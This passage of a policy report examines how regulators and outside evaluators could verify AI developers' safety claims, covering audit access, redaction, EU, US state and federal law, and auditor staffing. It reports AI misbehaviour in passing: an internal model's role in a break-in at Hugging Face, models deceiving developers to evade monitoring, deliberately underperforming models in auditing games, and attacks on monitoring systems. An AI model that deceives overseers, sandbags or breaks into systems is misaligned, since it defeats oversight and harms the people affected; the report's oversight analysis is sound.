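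METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. Embedding evaluators in a company could make this worse, since people who share an office for months tend to become friends. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but a team that uses the company's laptops, offices and tools can hardly avoid some operational dependence.

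METR's record of criticising Anthropic's reports is some evidence against capture, but an auditor may soften a report without abandoning its conclusions. In the OpenAI investigation, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR stands by its findings but admits that the worry influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

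A separate problem is that redaction can keep evidence from public authorities as well as competitors. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic declined to give a House of Commons committee the full version of METR's November assessment. In a letter on the company's behalf, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) gave much the same reason as was given for the redactions in the published version.

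The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping the material out of print but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). The distinction between publishing the material and sharing it in confidence is reasonable, since Anthropic had already let outsiders at METR see the evidence. A committee of politicians might find it harder to keep a secret than a few researchers under contract, but White did not make that argument.

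Auditors also need to know how to use the access they get. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. The industry's Frontier Model Forum maintains that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, partly because internal teams know their own systems so well. Their knowledge is also a reason to let auditors talk to them.

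### Keeping secrets during an audit

Companies have good reasons to be careful about granting access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards, and a competitor who learned the company's training methods could save years of work. Internal logs may contain customers' private conversations. Even ordinary API access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used it to recover training data and to train imitations of a model.

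An auditor that holds secrets from several companies is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes neither group saw anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

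The right protection depends on how large the secret is. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an improvement to a training algorithm. To protect bulk information, the company can have the auditor work on its machines and limit how much data can leave. At 100 megabytes a day, copying the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model would take almost four years. A data limit can't protect secrets short enough for an auditor to remember, so companies rely on confidentiality agreements for them.

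Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those auditors can then report whether the evidence supports a claim without taking the material away. Auditors in other industries already get similar access. Financial auditors see results before investors do, and security firms examine critical source code.

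Supervised queries reveal even less of what the company wants to protect. The auditor writes a question or a piece of code, and the company checks it for anything that might leak secrets, runs it on its own machines, and returns only the answer. For example, Apollo Research proposes that an auditor could send instructions for grading training transcripts, and the company would have a model apply them and report the scores. The auditor would probably still need to read some raw transcripts to write good enough instructions, so the company could release only the highest-scoring examples, or those on which two grading models disagree most.

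The lie detection experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that such a query might need little data. Their detector used a summary of 256 numbers from a hidden layer for each transcript. At two bytes per number, the summaries of 3,000 transcripts would total about 1.5 megabytes, roughly one ninety-thousandth the size of the 70-billion-weight model. A company could supply them with almost no risk of leaking its weights. But the auditor would have to trust that the numbers were genuine or demand proof that they came from the right model.

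Apollo Research also suggests developing these methods on an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value, or on the short stretch of training between two snapshots that behave differently. Either would be an easy way for a regulator and a company to begin, but the regulator would learn little about the rest of the newest model's training.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators may need to keep their test questions from the company, which could otherwise prepare its model for them. If the company must approve every query in advance, it will see all the questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise call for safeguards that protect evaluators as well as model data when auditors work remotely. One possible solution is a trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a processor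 described earlier, which could hold the company's weights and the auditor's questions and release only the score.

### The least access for each claim

The access a regulator needs varies across the five sentences in Northmere's press release. To check two of them, it needs company records but no access to Tern 4. The table lists the minimum access needed for a serious check of each sentence, assuming the company does not falsify its records or the model's replies.

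| Kind of claim | Least access that could test it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test score: Tern 4 refused 97 per cent of harmful prompts | Black-box access, with the exact prompts, settings and grading rule | Whether the model had seen the test in training |
| Identity: the released model is the tested one | Black-box access to the live service, plus replies from a sealed copy of the tested model | Whether a very similar model is answering; excluding that takes cryptographic proof or attestation |
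| Absence: Tern 4 has no hidden goals | White-box access, training data and earlier snapshots, though a single bad reply to a customer could refute the claim | Whether the auditors' tools missed a goal |
| Process: independent experts tested it for four weeks | Outside-the-box access to the contract, access logs and testers' notes | Whether the testing was any good |
| Research speed-up: less than a factor of two | Outside-the-box access to project records, unreleased models' scores and staff | How much of the speed-up is due to AI |

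## What can regulators legally demand to see?

METR saw Anthropic's records because Anthropic gave it access. To check claims without a company's agreement, a regulator needs legal powers to demand documents, test the model, inspect its internals, publish findings and punish false claims. The law may provide only some of these powers. California, for example, can fine a company for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but it has no routine access to the files that would show the statement was misleading.

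Anyone can test a released model by opening a customer account, but a regulator needs legal power to test a model before release or to test a version without its safeguards.

Laws also differ in what they require an auditor to judge. Suppose Northmere has promised to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon. A compliance auditor checks that Northmere ran those tests and acted on the results as promised. An auditor examining the model itself tries to find out whether Tern 4 can help someone make such a weapon. Northmere could pass the compliance audit with a dangerous model if its tests were too easy, or fail it with a harmless model because it had skipped the tests.

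### The European Union

The European Union's 2024 AI Act allows regulators to demand documents and to examine models directly. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, a category that includes large language models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires companies to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

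Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. The office can do this if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. So the Act doesn't provide for routine inspection of every model before release.

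Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is an odd example because it reveals little about how a language model behaves. An inspector looking for a hidden goal needs the weights and activations, which the article doesn't mention. "Further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them, but a company could dispute that in court.

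The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for negligently or deliberately giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. This penalty applies to what a company tells the Commission, not to its press releases. But Northmere could be fined for a false reply if the Commission formally asked whether the released model was the one that had been tested, and the answer bore on Northmere's duties under the Act. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so it can't publish everything it finds.

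These enforcement powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. After four months, it is too early to know how the Commission will use Article 92 or how courts will interpret it.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have independent evaluators test those models before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators of their choice free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards.

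It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises the question because OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš warns companies not to assume such models are outside the Act.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act mostly applies to models placed on the market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, describes the exemption for internal use as covering a company's own model only if the model's work is not essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's products might well be essential.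 Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, so a court could still find the model exempt.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 and relies on developers publishing information. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. For each new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

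Companies and members of the public can also report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects whistleblowers who disclose serious dangers (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers at least some models that a company never sells.

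California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic probably didn't violate this ban when it counted a missing survey answer as a no, because the error was minor and the company may well have believed its explanation.

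A more serious falsehood could be hard to discover. METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic gave it material that wasn't public. The California Attorney General can subpoena documents in an investigation, but first needs a reason to open one, such as a tip from an employee. SB 53 gives no state official a standing right to test a model or examine its weights.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, presents SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. The law firm Akerman, however, says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. Akerman's account of the law's powers is more accurate. *Trust but Verify* itself acknowledges that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make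 sure that the government hears about serious incidents. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the incident reports.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much the same plan. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies, but the law requires no independent audit.

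### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois added an audit requirement to this approach when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the requirement as having no counterpart in California or New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the change a shift from transparency to verification.

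The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but hardly exist for AI.

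The company must let the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The auditor could therefore make a METR-style comparison of the public and private texts without needing an invitation. The company can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. An auditor who couldn't take notes would struggle to check a long risk report against hundreds of test results.

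The law doesn't mention testing the model or inspecting its weights. An auditor might argue that rerunning a test was reasonably necessary to check that the company had run it properly. The company could reply that the law entitles auditors to "materials", meaning the records of the test, and that the audit is about compliance.

The audit may still cover more than the company's framework. The auditor must judge compliance with all of Section 10 of the law, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the law requires an auditor who finds such a statement in a system card to report it as a breach. This is the closest any enacted American law comes to a routine audit of published claims. If Northmere exaggerated how often Tern 4 refused to write insults, however, the audit wouldn't cover it, because the claim has nothing to do with catastrophic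 risk.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as it can without revealing what it removed. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and they can request the report only with the same redactions. The regulator may therefore see less than the private auditor, who has access to the full evidence. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to obtain some. The Attorney General might do so in a lawsuit.

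The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the first fine would be at most 0.005 per cent of that. The public audit report may matter more to such a company than the fine.

A company can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. A promise to test each model "as appropriate" for dangerous biological knowledge is harder to audit, and harder to break, than a promise to spend 200 hours on that testing. Illinois requires the framework to address ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but sets no minimum safety standard for them.

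### Rules for the auditors

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813, Chapter 179 of that year's statutes (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The state has until January 2028 to certify these organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, published by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. His office describes the framework as voluntary.

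AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. CalMatters reports that people will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the register. From the same date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to Xinhua, both laws use this term for a review of the internal arrangements a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, an investigation that a company invites for its own reasons, such as the one Anthropic invited METR to do, might not count as a covered audit.

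Neither law lets California see anything inside an AI company. They determine who can act as an auditor, which will matter if another law makes audits compulsory. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards are still developing and it feared California would add to a patchwork of rules. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

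According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend a law. The bill itself provides no access to models or company records.

### California's ASSURE Act proposal

On 7 December 2026 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act* (2026) describes its main change as embedded evaluators, whom the state would assign to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. In Illinois, the company chooses its auditor. If the state assigns the evaluator, the company can't choose a lenient one or drop a critical one.

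The bill would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, not only before release. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or to make a company disclose information about it.

Bauer-Kahan's office argues that SB 53 leaves it unclear whether companies had to report any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Under SB 53 and the nearly identical Illinois text, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. AI agents that break into another company's servers during a cybersecurity test, without hurting anyone, may meet neither condition.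 The new bill would cover such incidents and cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in immediate danger.

In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill and summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. He notes that it would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ calculations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, as a catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore make it much easier to treat Northmere's claim about how much AI speeds up its research as a statement about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 forbids companies to make false statements about such risks.

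Federal law could override all of these rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which has not been formally introduced. It would block for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

### The FRONTIER Act and voluntary federal testing

The United States has no federal law that requires AI companies to submit frontier models for inspection. The government's testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test major new models before and after release. Companies can stop cooperating, and CAISI can't use the agreements to block a release.

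Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would change this. It provides for both a compliance audit and a deeper assessment. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The compliance audit would apply to frontier developers that, over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Long passages match the Illinois audit provisions almost word for word, but the auditor would have access to "materials, records, personnel, systems", whereas Illinois guarantees only materials. The auditor could therefore ask staff why a survey answer is missing. Access to "systems" would also make it easier to insist on testing the model.

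The assessment would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An assessor licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the company's framework, practices and safeguards were adequate, regardless of what the company had promised. The assessor would have the same broad access, and the company could impose only narrowly tailored security restrictions. The assessor's report would have to describe any material limits on access. The department could also order extra assessments, for instance after a serious incident or to reproduce an earlier finding.

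The assessor would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it before officials saw it. The company could redact the public version, but the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security would review redactions that federal or participating state officials considered too broad. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could also demand the full report and its supporting evidence. These terms would avoid much of the difficulty that redactions caused with METR's November assessment.

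The standard for passing the assessment is less satisfactory. The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The damage averages $10 billion a year, so an assessor who compared only the averages would pass the model. The bill doesn't prescribe this calculation, and regulations could set a stricter method. But assessors would still have to estimate the benefits of a new model and the chance of a disaster that has never happened, so two honest assessors could easily disagree.

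The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than the one in Illinois. It covers only the required report on a new model, and only if the company knowingly gives inaccurate information or a false impression. It would not cover a false statement made only in a press release. Penalties could be much larger, because each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A 90-day violation could cost the company $90 million.

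The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. After a published audit, by contrast, the company decides what to do about the findings.

### Deceptive advertising and investor fraud

American law already covers some false claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and can demand documents and written answers in an investigation. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. To challenge Northmere's 97 per cent figure, the FTC wouldn't necessarily have to prove that Tern 4 refused fewer harmful prompts. It could argue that Northmere's test was too weak to support the figure.

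The FTC used this approach against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general writing found an accuracy of 53 per cent, barely better than chance, and that the company had trained the underlying model only on academic writing. A final order in August 2025 bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the facts, but the case shows that a regulator can challenge a published score using outside tests and the company's own records, without studying the model's weights.

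Securities law protects investors from false claims, including claims about AI. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of claiming to use AI on its clients' data when it did not. The rules are stricter for a company that offers shares to the public, because investors can sue over a materially false statement or omission in its registration document (Form S-1) without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This applies to companies such as Anthropic, whose S-1 included a statement about its threshold for research acceleration. The same statement in a system card wouldn't automatically carry that liability.

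Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose evidence. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has ruled on this claim. If the case proceeds, the state can demand relevant internal documents through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Discovery could reveal far more than SB 53's reports, but only after the harm has happened.

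### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, in some cases before release, but companies give it access voluntarily. It can't compel a company to hand over weights or fine it for refusing. Parliament's position is not much stronger. Anthropic declined to give a Commons committee the full version of METR's assessment. The UK does have strong powers over misleading advertising. Its Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, a higher maximum than in the EU's AI Act. But a claim about hidden goals or research speed may be hard to connect to a consumer's decision to buy.

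### The case for each design

Of the laws covered here, only Illinois's requires regular compliance audits. The EU's AI Act allows regulators to examine a model, but only when they have a reason to. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to undergo both compliance audits and model examinations. California's and New York's current laws rely on disclosure, with investigations if something seems wrong.

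A compliance audit has a clear criterion, because the auditor compares what the company did with what it promised. It relies mainly on documents and interviews, so it poses little risk to the company's model weights. It can also uncover problems that no test of the model would reveal, such as a miscounted survey answer. Companies know their models best, so a law that lets them choose their own precautions can keep working as the technology changes. *Trust but Verify* makes this argument for SB 53 and warns that governments could otherwise entrench ineffective policies.

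However, a company that writes its own promises also chooses what auditors will check. Anthropic's regular cybersecurity exercises had missed the conditions in which its models broke into outside systems, so an auditor could have confirmed every exercise without learning about the danger. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department issue minimum requirements for frameworks, but these would help only with dangers that officials had already thought of.

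An auditor who examines the model can look for dangers the company never promised to test for, and doesn't have to trust the company's records. That matters most when the company has made an honest mistake about its model, because its records would contain the same mistake. But auditing games have shown that finding no problems can be weak evidence of safety, and an official examination might make the public more confident than it should be. Examining the model also puts more secrets at risk and requires a standard for how much danger is acceptable, which the FRONTIER Act defines only in very general terms.

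The two designs work best together because a regular compliance audit can show where a company's evidence is weak, and a regulator with the power to examine the model can then run the missing test. Illinois currently has no explicit power to order that test. The EU has the power but does not require a yearly audit that could identify those weaknesses.

The table compares the five powers under each system. It omits California's SB 813 and AB 1405 and Virginia's HB 797 because they grant none of these powers. The entries for the ASSURE Act are tentative because lawmakers have only just begun to consider it.

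| Law and status | Demand documents | Test the model | Inspect its internals | Publish findings | Punish a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, if documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risk | Probably, though it names source code and not weights | Limited by duties of confidentiality | False replies to the Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
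| California SB 53, in force | Set reports, and subpoenas in an investigation | No | No | Anonymised summaries of incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Set reports, and subpoenas in an investigation | No | No | Official annual reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Full files for the auditor, a redacted report for the state | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The company publishes a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
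| California ASSURE Act, proposed | Through embedded evaluators and emergency orders | Possibly, through embedded evaluators | Possibly, through embedded evaluators | Emergency orders could require disclosure | Would build on SB 53 |
| US FRONTIER Act, proposed | Yes, including the full assessment report | Through a licensed assessor | Through a licensed assessor, if reasonably necessary | Redacted reports, with official review of redactions | Knowing falsehoods in required reports: up to $1 million a day |
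| US consumer protection law, in force | Yes, in an investigation | As a customer | No specific power | Yes, in complaints and orders | Orders to stop, with fines for breaking them |
| United Kingdom, current position | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Misleading consumers: up to 10% of turnover |

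## What staff, equipment and independence would auditing bodies need?

A legal power to inspect models is of little use to an agency without staff who can carry out the inspections. Evaluators have disclosed how many people and how much time several recent audits took, which is enough to estimate roughly how many people a regulator would need.

### What one audit takes

A small job can take one person less than a month. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. For a larger job, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors.

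| Engagement | People and time | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring | 1 person for 3 weeks | 3 |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI | 3 people for 6 days on site | About 4, plus work elsewhere |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | 28 |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | About 104, if all work full time |

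Even a long audit may answer only a narrow question. METR spent 28 person-weeks at Anthropic on research speed alone. In the UK AI Security Institute's game with deliberately underperforming models, the auditors spent 240 person-hours (six person-weeks) on five models and still misjudged three.

### A year's work for ten developers

Suppose a regulator oversees ten frontier developers, each with four major releases a year, and an auditor works 44 weeks a year after holidays and training. Ten is a guess at the number of American and Chinese companies near the frontier. Four releases is probably too low for the busiest developers, since Anthropic launched at least five models or pairs of models in 2026.

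The estimate below allows 28 person-weeks per developer per year for checking documents, as in METR's assessment of research speed. For running tests, it assumes three people for four weeks per release, which is not a disclosed figure. For inspecting internals, it uses the 104 person-weeks of Apollo Research's pilot.

| Work | Person-weeks each time | Times a year | Person-weeks a year | Full-time auditors |
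|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking documents | 28 | 10 | 280 | 6 |
| Running tests | 12 | 40 | 480 | 11 |
| Inspecting internals, once a year per developer | 104 | 10 | 1,040 | 24 |
| Inspecting internals, every major release | 104 | 40 | 4,160 | 95 |

A regulator that did all three kinds of work would need about 41 auditors if it inspected each developer's models once a year, and about 112 if it inspected every release. Managers, lawyers, security staff and tool builders might add another 50%, bringing the totals to about 61 and 168.

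The figures for internal inspection are the least certain. Apollo Research's team will also study training, evaluations and internal use, so looking inside the model alone might take much less time. If it took a quarter of the time, yearly inspections would need 6 auditors instead of 24. The figure for documents may be too low, because an Illinois safety framework covers ten subjects and METR studied only one subject. With five developers instead of ten, every total would halve.

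A regulator staffed for the average workload would also fall behind in busy periods. With 40 releases a year and four weeks of testing for each, it would have about three releases to test at any time. If launches fell at random, there would be more than six at once about 4 per cent of the time, so a regulator that didn't want to delay releases would need six teams of three, or 18 testers instead of 11. Companies often launch close together to answer a competitor, which would make the peaks higher.

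*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts bill would require a compliance audit every year and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Apollo Research's pilot also lasts four months, so if each assessment were that thorough, a developer would have a team of six in its offices permanently. Auditing ten developers for one state would take 60 people. If several states required separate audits, the same few specialists would have to repeat much of the work.

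### Computing and secure premises

The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. If each document review and each round of testing used the same amount, ten reviews and 40 rounds would require $20 million of computing a year. At $300,000 per employee, including overheads, a staff of 61 would cost about $18 million a year and a staff of 168 about $50 million. The regulator would therefore need $38 million to $70 million a year, not counting the computing for internal inspection.

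Developers could easily afford a levy to cover this. The higher figure comes to $7 million per developer, about 0.2 per cent of the average yearly spending on AI at which the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules would begin to apply.

Inspecting a model's internals requires chips with enough memory to hold the model. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each needs at least two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the largest models need many more. The inspection tools add to the computation. A verbaliser that writes 500 tokens for every token it examines would write five billion tokens to describe 1,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens written, that would cost $50,000. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of break-ins. If each of those were also 10,000 tokens long, describing them all would cost about $24 billion.

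A regulator doesn't need to own chips for most audit work, because companies will want to keep their weights on their own machines. But the regulator then depends on the company for computing power, and the company could slow an audit by rationing it. The regulator would still need its own machines for models with public weights, for test questions it wants to keep secret, and for any AI systems that help with the audit.

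An auditing body would also need secure premises for its notes, draft reports and test questions. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know that an unreleased model exists or who developed it, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies but makes it harder for a small staff to work together, because an auditor who gets stuck can't ask colleagues outside the project for help.

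*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report funded by Google, lists seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluation. They include model theft and the risk that an evaluator's access may continue after the evaluation ends. The remedies include limiting each person's access to what the task requires and setting an expiry date. These measures are routine in computer security, but somebody has to administer them for every auditor at every company.

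### What agencies and evaluators have now

The European Union has the strongest powers in force, but few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With the same allowance for support staff, checking documents and running tests for ten developers would take about 26 people. The unit could just about do both if it had no other duties and everyone had the right skills, but it couldn't also inspect the models' internals every year.

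The AI Office has begun with formal requests for information, the kind of work that needs the fewest resources. It sent the first ones to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that a team of 36 will act selectively and mostly on complaints. It also reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030. That is close to the 168 in the estimate above, but the match is partly coincidence, because the Commission's staff also have work that the estimate leaves out.

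The UK's AI Security Institute is larger. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of about £66 million a year and access to national supercomputers. Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or about 15 a year, compared with the 40 assumed here. Many of its staff do research instead of testing, so it could probably assess more if it had to.

CAISI, its American counterpart, started with much less. Congress gave it at most $10 million in 2024, which would pay for 33 people at $300,000 each and leave almost nothing for computing. The British and American figures are old and may have changed.

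This comparison doesn't include the European unit's budget and computing resources or the American centre's current staff and computing resources. It also has no figures for California's Office of Emergency Services or Illinois's emergency management agency. The missing figures may not be secret. Irwin points out that states have smaller budgets than the federal government.

Figures for the total size of the main non-profit evaluators are also missing, but METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. The free computing for the Hugging Face investigation was worth 8 per cent of the amount sought for one line of work. METR depends on donations, and replacing the free computing that companies provide would use up a noticeable part of its budget.

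### Who can do the work?

Law firms and accountants can already check documents, and many software engineers could learn to run tests. People who can inspect a large model's internals are much scarcer. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that doesn't exist.

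Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big accounting firms already have much of the expertise, and that the missing piece is a law that requires audits and rewards auditors. Freedman runs an organisation that campaigns for licensed private auditors, so he has a motive to be optimistic. Still, demand for audits would probably draw more people into the field, as it did for accountants and security testers.

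Their list shows that the skills exist, but not that enough people have them. The same organisations appear repeatedly. METR, for example, has six people at Anthropic, plans two assessments at OpenAI, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office and is a partner of the UK institute. A regulator that wanted to check METR's work at Anthropic would find some of the best-qualified reviewers at METR.

A company could also buy much of the available expertise. In November, OpenAI chose four organisations as outside assessors, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work,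 and it is hard to see it as an audit.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, takes a stricter view. He told Krywko that an audit team must include someone for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a job that none of them does. For example, an auditor who has never designed training rewards might read the files and miss a reward that encourages the model to hide its mistakes.

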